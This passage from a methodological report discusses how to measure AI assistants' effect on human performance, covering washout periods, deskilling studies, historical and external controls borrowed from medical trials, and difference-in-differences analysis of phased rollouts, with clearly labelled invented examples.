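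The next table shows invented recovery curves for three analysts. Each would score 60 without AI if they had never relied on it, and each scores 52 on the day they stop using it. One analyst's loss is entirely due to disruption and halves every three days. Another's skills have lapsed, and the loss halves with every 30 days of practice. The third never learned the missing skills.

| Days since stopping | Disruption | Lapsed skills | Skills never formed |
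|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 3 | 56 | 52.5 | 52 |
| 14 | 59.7 | 54.2 | 52 |
| 30 | 60 | 56 | 52 |
| 90 | 60 | 59 | 52 |

If analysts score 70 with AI, a trial on the first day would measure an uplift of 18 points for all three analysts, compared with 10 for people who never relied on AI. After two weeks, it would measure about 10 points for the disrupted analyst, 16 for the one with lapsed skills and 18 for the one who never learned. Measuring early therefore overstates AI's benefit compared with never having used it, and waiting corrects this only for losses that people recover from.

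Most people would have some mixture of these losses, so their scores might rise quickly at first, then slowly, and level off below 60. Some may also have learned from AI, in which case their unassisted scores would start above 60 and an early measurement would understate the uplift.

### Tests soon after AI use

Several experiments have tested people without AI shortly after giving some of them access to it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 online participants in total. In two, participants solved 11 or 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone solved three more without it. The other used reading comprehension questions.

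In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers spent up to 35 minutes on two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half had an assistant that could write all the code, and everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay about it. They took one test immediately afterwards and another about a week later, both without AI.

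| Experiment | Time of test | Score after using AI | Score of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Immediately | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions repeated | Immediately | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Immediately | 76% | 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | Immediately | 50% | 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes, essay topics | Immediately | 63.5% | 56.3% |
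| Contractor and Reyes, essay topics | One week later | 53.9% | 50.0% |

The programming scores come from Anthropic, which employs Tamkin. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.

The first fractions result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

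Liu and colleagues also found that people gave up more readily after losing AI. In the first fractions experiment, those who lost it skipped 20% of the test problems, compared with 11% for controls. In the repeat, the difference was smaller, 10% against 7%, and could easily be due to chance. The researchers removed the assistant without warning, so some of the skipping may reflect surprise or annoyance that would soon pass. They did no later tests and say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days.

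Liu and colleagues cite similar evidence from Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. The harm was smaller with a version designed as a tutor, which Contractor and Reyes describe as offering teacher-written hints instead of solutions. Liu and colleagues also cite Barcaui (2025), who found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

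By contrast, Contractor and Reyes's students knew more after using AI, and *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* found that people who had just used AI did no worse than controls on an unaided follow-up.

How people use AI may explain part of the disagreement. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the participants with access to AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who mainly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls' 77%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison may partly reflect differences between the people. The 37 who had access to AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%. They had practised without help, like the controls, so their 12-point lead over the controls is due to selection or chance.

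These experiments provide little evidence about washout. They changed what people did for less than an hour, and the controls spent that time practising or studying without AI. A lower score after using AI may therefore reflect a missed chance to learn, and is weak evidence about how a skill built up over years decays. Shen and Tamkin recruited only programmers who had already tried AI coding tools, so their controls had used AI before too.

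Contractor and Reyes's second test shows why a single measurement is risky. The benefit of AI fell by almost half in a week, from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9. In standard deviations, it fell by only a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.21, because the controls' scores varied less on the second test. To trace a recovery curve, researchers need tests that are equally hard and produce a similar spread of scores each time.

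### Doctors who used AI for months

Research on colonoscopy addresses the problem of habitual use more directly. Doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can mark suspicious ones on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date.

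The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The centres' data show how a trial among current users can give a different result from a comparison with the period before AI. After AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI and 22.4% of those without it, so AI appeared to add 2.9 percentage points. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate before AI arrived. Either difference could be due to chance, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because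 their unassisted doctors had become worse at finding adenomas.

This assumes that AI caused the drop, which a before-and-after comparison cannot establish. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. The patients also changed, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The two centres with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates were partly due to chance.

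Even if AI caused the drop, the study doesn't show how long the drop would last, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of 5,013 procedures in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

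| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI use. They suggest that deskilling may disappear once AI is gone, which would explain why the Polish study found a drop and theirs didn't.

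That is possible, but the evidence is weak. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their procedures in the last phase came on average 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The last phase also lasted months, so its average could hide a dip in the first weeks. The two studies involved different doctors, AI systems and outcomes, and perhaps the Norwegian doctors never lost any skill.

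Training with AI may not prevent people from learning. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to those who had trained conventionally, and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later procedures. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so a difference in talent between two or three of them could have produced the result. The AI also only pointed things out for the doctor to judge, which leaves a trainee much more to practise than a chatbot that writes the whole report.

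### Randomly taking AI away

Medical researchers can use a randomised withdrawal trial when all the participants already take a drug. They start with patients who are doing well on it, randomly switch some of them to a placebo, and compare how many in each group get worse. They don't need to recruit untreated patients, and the trial measures the effect of continuing the drug compared with stopping.

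Stopping a treatment can also cause problems. People who suddenly give up an antidepressant may feel anxious and sleep badly, which can look like the return of their depression and make the drug seem more effective than it is. Researchers try to avoid this by reducing the dose gradually and checking whether patients get worse mainly in the first days. A study of AI could likewise lower participants' daily message limit before cutting off their access. But it could not use a placebo, and its results would apply only to people who had already adopted AI.

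*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) provides a model for doing this with technology. The researchers recruited regular Facebook users who would accept a payment to deactivate their accounts, randomly selected some of them to do so, and compared them with the rest. Asking about the payment before randomising matters because both groups then consist of people willing to stop. The study still loses those who refuse, but their absence affects both groups equally.

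In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. The one-day group was the control, and its short break was meant to make the two groups' experiences more similar and reduce differences in dropout.

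A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT history for messages sent from any device. Of the 306 people who had to stop for two weeks, 86% completed the final survey, and 81% of those appeared to have fully complied, leaving 214 people, or 70% of the original group. The true share may be lower, because someone who used a different chatbot on a phone would be detected only if they admitted it. In the control group, 74% completed the final survey, perhaps because their bonus was only $5.71, compared with $80 for the two-week group.

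Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. The difference in daily socialising grew over the two weeks, so participants were still changing when the abstention ended. Two weeks after they could use AI again, those who had abstained were 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the controls and felt more competent. In a crossover, these effects would carry over from the period without AI into the period with it, and c₀ would not be zero.

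Zhao and colleagues did not test what people could do without AI, so their results don't show how fast skills recover. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable! (2026)* looked at work more directly by asking South Korean office workers who relied heavily on AI to avoid it for four working days and keep a diary. But the study analysed only ten people and had no comparison group, and the diaries recorded disruptions without measuring performance.

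A longer break is also hard to enforce. U.S. Right to Know's *Blocking mobile phone internet for two weeks may boost mood, mental health* describes a trial in which 467 people agreed to block the internet on their phones, half for the first two weeks and half for the next two. Only 119 (25.5%) kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The benefits grew with each day of the break, according to WBHM's *A break from your smartphone can reboot your mood*. If the same holds for AI, the people who abstain long enough to show the full effect will be an unusual minority.

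### How long to wait

The evidence doesn't support any particular washout length for AI. No published experiment appears to have taken AI away from habitual users and tested their unaided work repeatedly as they adjusted. Zhao and colleagues show that many paid volunteers can go without AI for two weeks, but not that two weeks is long enough for a washout. Pedersen and colleagues' results are consistent with either a recovery within months or no loss at all.

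To avoid measuring participants' confusion on their first day without AI, a researcher could reasonably give them a week or two to practise the work without it. The report should then describe the comparison group as, for example, "regular users who had stopped for 14 days", because calling them untreated would be wrong. A firm choosing software, or a developer comparing a new model with the last one, doesn't need a washout.

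Researchers could find the right length for the washout period by randomly assigning regular users to give up AI or keep using it, then testing both groups without AI on days 1, 3, 7, 14, 28 and 56. Everyone would get better at the tests with practice, so recovery should be measured by how much more the people who stopped improve than those who continued. Some participants should take their first test on a randomly chosen later day, to show whether the repeated tests themselves restore lapsed skills. The researchers should also record how much unaided work people do between tests.

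If the difference between the groups stops changing, most of the disruption is probably over, but slow relearning is easy to mistake for a plateau. In the table of recovery curves, the analyst with lapsed skills gains only 1.6 points between days 14 and 28. With 100 people per group and the same standard deviation (15) and ρ (0.6) as before, the margin of error for the difference in improvement is about 3.7 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take roughly 1,400 people per group. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a change counts as a plateau, and recruit enough people to detect anything larger.

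Even a true plateau doesn't mean that participants have fully recovered. The analyst who never learned the skills scores 52 on every test, and so appears to have lost nothing by using AI. A researcher needs results from comparable people who learned the work without AI to find out that this analyst would otherwise have scored 60.

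## Using records from before AI and other outside comparison groups

Exam archives, project logs and data from old experiments may already contain results from people who learned their work without AI. The consultancy could give today's analysts the assistant and compare their reports with ones its analysts wrote in 2021. Medical researchers would call the 2021 group a historical control, because its data come from before the treatment was available. Historical controls are one type of external control, a comparison group from outside the trial. Another is a group of patients at a different hospital in the same year.

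A study that uses records from 2021 as its control group doesn't require anyone to give up AI, and the people in those records can't have used ChatGPT because it hadn't been released. But without random assignment, anything else that changed between 2021 and now will look like an effect of AI.

### When medicine accepts outside controls

Medical researchers have good reason to distrust these comparisons. In 1982, Sacks, Chalmers and Smith looked at treatments tested in both randomised trials and trials with historical controls, and found that the trials with historical controls favoured the new treatment more. E10, an international guideline published by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2001, suggests a reason. Untreated patients from old records tend to do worse than seemingly similar controls in randomised trials, possibly because trials have stricter entry rules and admit healthier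 people.

*Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983) found the same weakness among 145 papers on heart attacks. In 58% of the trials with non-random controls, the treated and control groups differed significantly in at least one characteristic that affects recovery, compared with 14% of the trials with blinded randomisation.

E10 therefore reserves external controls for treatments with a dramatic effect on a disease whose course is highly predictable, and it requires an objective outcome. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* (Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) lists drugs that the FDA approved with the help of data from such controls. One trial compared the survival of nine patients who had a rare enzyme deficiency with that of 21 earlier patients. Eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy, was a more doubtful case. Researchers compared 12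 patients who took it with 13 from registries, partly on how far they could walk in six minutes, which depends on effort. The FDA approved the drug even though an advisory panel had voted against it.

Peto and Pike write in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* that historical controls may be enough if a treatment "cures almost everyone who would previously have died". AI sometimes has effects that large. If people who had never programmed could build working apps in an afternoon, researchers wouldn't need a concurrent control group to conclude that AI had helped them. They would need one to conclude that AI had raised the quality of analysts' reports from 65 to 71.

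The FDA's draft guideline *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) asks companies to choose the control group and the analysis before the trial starts, so they can't pick the old data that make a drug look best. It also warns about "immortal time", a period that people must survive to be counted in one group but not in the other. An AI study could make the same mistake by counting analysts as AI users only after a month of training with the assistant. Analysts who struggled and quit in that month would be missing from the AI group, while the 2021 records would still include similar analysts.

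The European Union has no specific guidance yet. EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) scheduled discussion of a draft for the end of 2026 and adoption by mid-2027. (The EMA is the EU's medicines regulator.)

### Pocock's conditions in AI studies

In 1976, the statistician Stuart Pocock set out conditions for combining historical controls with randomised ones. The historical controls must have received the same standard treatment as the randomised ones, in a recent study with the same entry rules and methods of evaluation, and must resemble the new patients in ways that matter. The same organisation and largely the same investigators must have run both studies, and there must be no other reason to expect different results. For a study of AI assistants, the equivalent conditions are the same task, scoring and setting, similar people, and no other change.

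Comparing new results with records from before AI requires both groups to have done the same task. But an exam question from 2019 may be online now, where participants can find it and AI developers can train on it. A model trained on the answer will appear more useful than it would be on new work. The task can also change while its wording stays the same. Students may do worse on a topic because their school has dropped it from the curriculum, and a spreadsheet exercise is easier with newer software, even with its AI features switched off.

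Both groups need to be scored the same way. New graders may be stricter than the old ones, or may recognise AI's style and mark it differently. Even identical scoring doesn't help if nearly everyone gets full marks. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) compared students with a cohort from before generative AI and found no significant difference in assignment scores. But students could resubmit each assignment until their program passed every test, so scores were high in all years and could hardly have revealed an effect.

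A comparison with people from before AI works best when the two groups are otherwise similar. Students who started university in 2022 had spent part of secondary school in pandemic lockdowns, so comparing them with the class of 2018 mixes the effects of AI with those of lost schooling. Admissions changed too. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) examined whether students' pre-college test scores predict their grades less well since ChatGPT's release, as they might if AI were doing much of the students' work. Its baseline, autumn 2016 to autumn 2019, avoids the pandemic. It found no detectable change in how well scores predicted grades in the courses most susceptible to AI, and ruled out a weakening of more than about a sixth.

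However, students who entered that university from 2021 onwards could apply without test scores, and those who did earned lower first-term grades (an average of 3.53, compared with 3.68), so the later students with scores are a select group. The researchers repeated the analysis using only students who had entered by autumn 2020, and the result held. This check would be hard to run on data from after 2024, since most students who entered a four-year degree in 2020 would have graduated by then.

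Historical controls should come from the same setting as the treated group, because pay, supervision and stakes all affect how hard people work. METR has published the full data from its early-2025 trial, so other researchers could use its 110 no-AI tasks as historical controls, but they would need developers with similar experience, working on similarly mature projects for similar pay.

Comparing a course with earlier cohorts isolates the effect of AI only if nothing else about the course changed. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a programming course that allowed AI, but also introduced interviews about students' code and moved lectures out of class time. Even a clear improvement could have come from any of these three changes. The comparison cohorts, from autumn 2023 and autumn 2024, also came after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show what students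 did before AI.

That study does show how much results can vary between ordinary years. The new course's scores ranged from 0.15% below the earlier cohorts' to 2.4% above them, depending on the exam and the year. On one exam, the two earlier cohorts differed by 1.9%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a researcher with only one earlier cohort could easily mistake normal variation for an effect of AI.

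### How much drift a large archive can bear

Old records are appealing because there are so many of them. As an invented example, suppose the consultancy can find 25 analysts who will work without AI now, and has 400 scored reports from 2021, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group. The standard error, or typical chance error in an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. It is 10/√25 = 2 points for the current controls and 10/√400 = 0.5 points for the historical ones.

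Now suppose that scores without AI have drifted by 3 points since 2021 because the graders changed. The total error of the historical average combines chance and drift:

total error = √(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.04

The 400 old reports therefore give a less accurate estimate than the 25 new ones. The two would be equally accurate if the drift were √(2² − 0.5²), or about 1.9 points. More old reports would barely help, because even 40,000 of them would leave an error of 3 points.

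A large archive also makes wrong answers look certain. If 100 analysts used an assistant that had no effect, but scores had drifted up by 3 points for other reasons, a comparison with the old reports would show a statistically significant benefit about three times in four.

The firm can combine the two groups. If drifts of about 3 points in either direction are typical, the best combination gives the old average a weight of 30% and the current one 70%. Its total error is about 1.7 points, less than that of either group alone.

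### Borrowing less when old and new data disagree

Researchers rarely know how large the drift is, so statisticians have developed methods that estimate it from the data. A power prior counts each old result as a fraction, a, of a new one. If the 25 current controls average 65 and the 400 old ones average 62, the combined estimate is

(25 × 65 + a × 400 × 62) / (25 + a × 400)

If the weight a is 0, the researcher ignores the old reports and the estimate is 65. With a = 1, every old report counts fully and the estimate is 62.2. With a = 0.05, the 400 old reports count as 20 and the estimate is 63.7. Researchers can fix a in advance or set it lower when the gap between the old and new averages is larger.

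With a commensurate prior, the researcher treats the true averages of the old and current controls as separate numbers and estimates how far apart they are likely to be. In a simplified version, the researcher squares the observed gap and subtracts the variance expected from chance (2² + 0.5² = 4.25). The remainder is the estimated variance due to drift, and it reduces the weight given to the old data.

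| Observed gap | The 400 old controls count as | Weight of the old average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points or less | 400 | 94% |
| 3 points | 20 | 44% |
| 6 points | 3 | 11% |

Full versions change the weight more smoothly, but all of them need current controls, because without them there is no gap to observe, and a handful may not be enough. If the true drift is 3 points, in about a third of trials chance will still make the gap look small enough for this simplified method to count all 400 old reports. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* warns that inconsistent old data can bias the estimated effect, produce more false positives and reduce the chance of detecting a real effect.

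*Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* describes another approach, in which researchers use the old controls only if they pass a test of equivalence with the current ones. If the test required the drift to be under 3 points, the old controls could never pass with 25 current controls, because the usual 90% confidence interval would extend 3.4 points either side of the observed gap. With 100 current controls and no drift, the old controls would pass about 70% of the time, but a researcher with that many current controls has less need of them.

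The FDA published draft guidance on these methods in January 2026. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that companies should justify any borrowing from outside data and work out beforehand how the design would perform, often by simulation. For an AI study, that means simulating how often a useless assistant would appear to help if scores had drifted by 1, 3 or 5 points.

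Today's controls have used AI before, so a gap between them and the class of 2021 may be due to lost skills as well as to new graders. Borrowing methods can't separate the two causes, and they discard the old data in either case. Discarding the data suits a study of today's analysts, but in a comparison with people who never had AI, the lost skill is part of the effect being measured.

### How HIV trials replaced the placebo group

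HIV researchers faced a similar loss of untreated controls. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. After daily pills proved effective, it became unethical to give a control group only a placebo. Researchers could have tested whether a new drug was at least nearly as good as the pills, but that requires knowing how much the pills help. Earlier trials among women had produced inconsistent results, and many participants had not taken the pills regularly.

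The PURPOSE 1 trial tested lenacapavir, an injection given every six months to prevent HIV. The researchers used the people screened for the trial as the comparison group instead of a placebo group. They screened 8,402 girls and women aged 16 to 25 in South Africa and Uganda who were not taking PrEP and had not had an HIV test in the past three months. People with a recent negative test were less likely to have HIV than others in the area, so including them would have made the infection rate look too low.

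Of the 8,094 who had a laboratory result, 504 had HIV. Further tests identified 92 of these infections as recent, partly from how tightly antibodies bound to the virus, because the binding strengthens over time. An infection typically counts as recent for about half a year, so the yearly rate is approximately

92 recent infections / (7,590 people without HIV × 0.5 years) = 2.4 per 100 person-years

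One person-year is one person followed for one year. The full calculation also allows for older infections that the tests wrongly label as recent, and gives 2.41, with a confidence interval from 1.82 to 3.19.

The researchers then randomly assigned eligible women without HIV to lenacapavir or to one of two daily pills, F/TAF and F/TDF.

| Group | People | New infections | Rate per 100 person-years |
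|---|---|---|---|
| Screened, not taking PrEP | 8,094 | 92 (recent) | 2.41 |
| Lenacapavir | 2,134 | 0 | 0 |
| F/TAF pill | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 |
| F/TDF pill | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 |

About 47 women in the lenacapavir group would have caught HIV at the background rate, but none did. Even if the true background rate were only half the estimate, 23 infections would have been expected, so an error in the estimate can't plausibly explain the result. The randomised comparison with F/TDF also favoured lenacapavir. The design was much less informative for F/TAF, whose infection rate was 16% below the background rate, with a confidence interval from 45% below to 28% above. A modest error in the background rate could have created or hidden a benefit.

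Parienti (2025), in *Background HIV Incidence in PURPOSE 1 and 2 PrEP Trials*, checked the background HIV rate against the rate among women who had been given pills but took fewer than two a week, and so had little or no protection. These women's estimated rate was 2.57, close to the background rate of 2.41. In PURPOSE 2, which enrolled men and gender-diverse people, the estimated rate among those who skipped their pills was 3.38, compared with a background rate of 2.37. Those who skipped their pills may have been at unusually high risk, and the estimate of 3.38 was very imprecise.

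Researchers can also work backwards from a group that received an existing treatment. *Evaluating adherence in an active-controlled HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis trial (PrEPVacc)* gives the formula:

untreated rate = rate on the pill / (1 − the pill's estimated risk reduction)

If the F/TDF pill had cut the risk by 30% in PURPOSE 1, for example, the untreated rate would be 1.69 / 0.7, or 2.41. But researchers have to estimate the 30% from other studies and from how regularly participants took the pill.

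A test in Lima shows how much it matters that the screened women came from the trial's own recruitment pool. *Comparing Approaches for Estimating Counterfactual HIV Incidence* (Gao, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) used data from three studies of men who have sex with men and transgender people. Different methods gave similar HIV rates within a study, but the rate in one study was about twice the rate in another. In the first, following people over time gave a rate of 10.9 per 100 person-years, and testing for recent infections gave 10.4. In the second, following people gave 5.6, and an estimate based on gonorrhoea infections gave 5.9.

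The researchers then predicted the second study's rate from the first study's participants, giving more weight to those who resembled the second group. They predicted 11.4, which was twice the true rate and less accurate than the unadjusted 10.9. The second study had offered participants PrEP and took place somewhat later, which may explain part of the gap. Even within one city, adjusting for the characteristics that researchers happened to record was not enough to predict the rate accurately.

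### What an AI equivalent would need

An AI study could copy this design by testing every applicant without AI, then giving the assistant to those admitted. The applicants' results would stand in for the control group, and nobody would have to work without AI for more than one test.

The applicants would have to be untreated, though. Only about 6% of the women randomised in PURPOSE 1 had ever used PrEP, whereas nearly all British undergraduates have used AI. Screening undergraduates would therefore measure what current AI users can do without it. The design suits groups that are still mostly unexposed, such as younger pupils or the staff of a firm that is about to introduce an assistant. Researchers would also have to rely on account histories, employers' logs and applicants' own answers to verify past use, because no blood test can detect it.

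The unaided results must also stay valid for the length of the study. The HIV design relies on the risk of infection staying about the same after screening, but skills change as people learn. If novices took a laboratory test at screening and again after eight weeks with AI, the measured effect of AI would include everything they would have learned anyway. A short task with two equally difficult versions would reduce this problem, but some participants should still take both versions without AI to measure the effect of practice.

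Admitting only low scorers would create another error, because some of them will have had a bad day and would score higher next time without any help. The researcher should either admit people regardless of their score or compare them with similar low scorers who took the test again without AI.

The direction of any remaining error also matters. Parienti argues that underestimating the background infection rate is acceptable, because if the infection rate among people taking a drug is below a low estimate, it is even further below the true background rate. In research on misuse, the cautious error is instead to overestimate the effect of AI.

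### Checks, and a bank of results without AI

Researchers can look for drift by comparing the old and new groups on an outcome that AI can't affect, such as scores on an admissions test that both groups took before they had access to AI, or the accuracy of a simple physical measurement in a laboratory. If the new group scores 3 points higher on such an outcome, something besides AI has changed. Subtracting those 3 points from the main result is correct only if that change affected both outcomes equally. The outcome should also be one that the suspected problem would affect. For example, a physical measurement won't reveal that essay graders have become stricter.

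Regrading old reports can directly reveal whether grading standards have changed. The consultancy could mix 100 of its 2021 reports with new ones, remove the dates and give them all to the same graders. If the old reports averaged 62 originally and average 64 now, the new graders are 2 points more generous. E10 recommends a similar blinded reassessment for medical trials. Graders may still recognise AI's style or an outdated reference, so the consultancy should also ask them to guess which reports are old.

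These checks are possible only if someone has kept the original work. A bank of no-AI results should contain the reports, programs or recordings themselves, along with the instructions, scoring rules, software versions, time limits and pay. It should also record who took part, who dropped out and how much each person had used AI before. Participants need to consent to later use of their work.

The bank's managers should keep the tasks secret and give each new study only some of them, so that a leak doesn't spoil the rest. If a few current volunteers do the same tasks without AI each year, researchers can detect drift in the scores and will have the current controls that borrowing methods need. Collecting results from people who have never used AI should take priority, since there will be fewer of them every year.

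Old results can also help readers judge a new trial that has its own control group. Peto and Pike suggest being suspicious of a significant result if the randomised controls did much worse than earlier patients. In a post for METR, an organiser of Active Site's trial describes its results as a baseline for what novices can do. On one task, 55% of that trial's controls succeeded. If a later trial reported a large benefit from AI but only 30% of its controls managed the same task, readers should ask whether those controls were unlucky, less motivated or out of practice before concluding that the models had improved.

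## Phased rollouts, bans and synthetic controls

Comparing today's reports with ones from 2021 mixes the effect of AI with everything else that has changed since. If one of the consultancy's offices still works without the assistant, researchers can use the change in its scores to estimate how much the other offices' scores would have changed anyway. They can use differences in access between offices, firms or countries in several ways, but they always need a comparison group that has less access to AI over the same months.

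### Difference-in-differences

Suppose the London office gets the assistant in January and the Paris office doesn't. (These scores are invented, as are those in the later examples.)

| Office | Before January | After January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, with the assistant from January | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Paris, without it | 66 | 70 | 4 |

After January both offices average 70, so comparing them at that point suggests that the assistant does nothing. London's own improvement of 10 points is misleading too, because Paris improved by 4 without any help. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

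(70 − 60) − (70 − 66) = 6

This answer is correct if London would also have improved by 4 points without the assistant. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It allows the two offices to start at different levels.

Researchers can't check parallel trends directly, because they can't observe what London would have scored after January without the assistant. They usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier months. This makes slow drifts less of a concern, but it can't rule out something else that happened in London in January, such as the arrival of a good editor. The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in points or percentages. Paris improved by 4 points, or about 6%. If London would have improved by the same percentage without the assistant, it would have reached 63.6, and the assistant's effect is 6.4 points.

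People must also not change their behaviour before the tool arrives. If London's analysts heard about the assistant in December and put off their hardest reports until they had it, their December scores would be too high, and the estimated effect would be too low.

Chatbots bias this comparison mainly when their use changes. If analysts in both offices used a free chatbot as much after January as before, the method still works, and it measures what the assistant adds beyond the chatbot. But if analysts in Paris start using chatbots after January, perhaps on the advice of colleagues in London, the 4-point improvement in Paris includes an effect of AI, and subtracting it makes the assistant look less useful than it is.

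### Who can serve as a control in a phased rollout

Firms often introduce a tool to one group of workers at a time. Paskov and colleagues list these phased rollouts among the remedies their interviewees proposed for uplift studies. Workers who are still waiting make good controls because they will get the tool soon, so they are probably more like the first recipients than people who will never get it are.

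Workers who already have the assistant are a different kind of control group. Suppose two teams would each score 60 every month without it. The assistant adds 4 points in a team's first month and 10 in its second, as people learn to use it.

| Team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the assistant from month 2 | 60 | 64 | 70 |
| B, with the assistant from month 3 | 60 | 60 | 64 |

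Between months 1 and 2, team B is still waiting, and the comparison gives the correct effect for a first month:

(64 − 60) − (60 − 60) = 4

Between months 2 and 3, team B gets the assistant and team A already has it. Using team A as the control gives

(64 − 60) − (70 − 64) = −2,

so the assistant appears to harm team B. The mistake is to treat team A's 6-point rise as something that would have happened to team B anyway, when it actually came from team A getting better at using the assistant. If the effect had stayed at 4 points, team A's score would not have changed in month 3, and the comparison would have been correct.

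Researchers long analysed rollouts with a regression that gives each team and each month its own constant. In this example, the regression averages the two comparisons and gives 1 point. But the assistant added an average of 6 points, from 4 and 10 in team A's two months with it and 4 in team B's one month. *Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, a chapter in an online textbook, describes newer methods that avoid this error by comparing workers only with others who never get the tool or haven't got it yet.

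These methods can't recover the 10-point effect in team A's second month with the tool, because by month 3 no team is still waiting for it and there is no valid control. A rollout that reaches everyone within weeks can therefore measure only what beginners gain. To measure later effects, a firm has to keep some teams waiting longer. It could also randomize the order in which teams get the tool, which makes parallel trends hold on average and prevents managers from giving it to their most promising staff first. Medical researchers call this design a stepped-wedge trial.

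### A rollout from before ChatGPT

The best-known study of a phased rollout is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It covers 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who used chat to answer technical questions from small American businesses. During the study, 1,636 of the agents got access to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore.

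Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before using the assistant, and only two people ran the sessions, so access spread gradually. Managers decided when each agent went and tried to avoid sending a whole team at once. In October 2020, 5% of the average team's active agents had the assistant, and by January 2021, 70% did.

The result depends heavily on the comparison. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, a difference of 47%. But the agents who got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. Adjusting for date and location reduces the gain to 24%. Comparing each agent with their own earlier performance, and adjusting for time in the job, reduces it to 15%, or 0.3 problems an hour, which is the study's main result.

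The 15% gain doesn't seem to come from using the wrong controls. It appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed about the same, so using agents who already had the assistant as controls would have distorted the result very little. The newer methods gave similar results.

Managers may still have picked agents who were about to improve. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date each agent's team first got access to predict when the agent would, and the estimated gain rose to 0.55 problems an hour. It would probably have fallen if managers' choices had inflated the original estimate. The firm had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers didn't know which agents were its controls, so they compared the pilot's AI users with all the agents who lacked access.

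Most of the rollout took place nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Agents waiting for training had no public chatbot to consult, which made them unusually clean controls.

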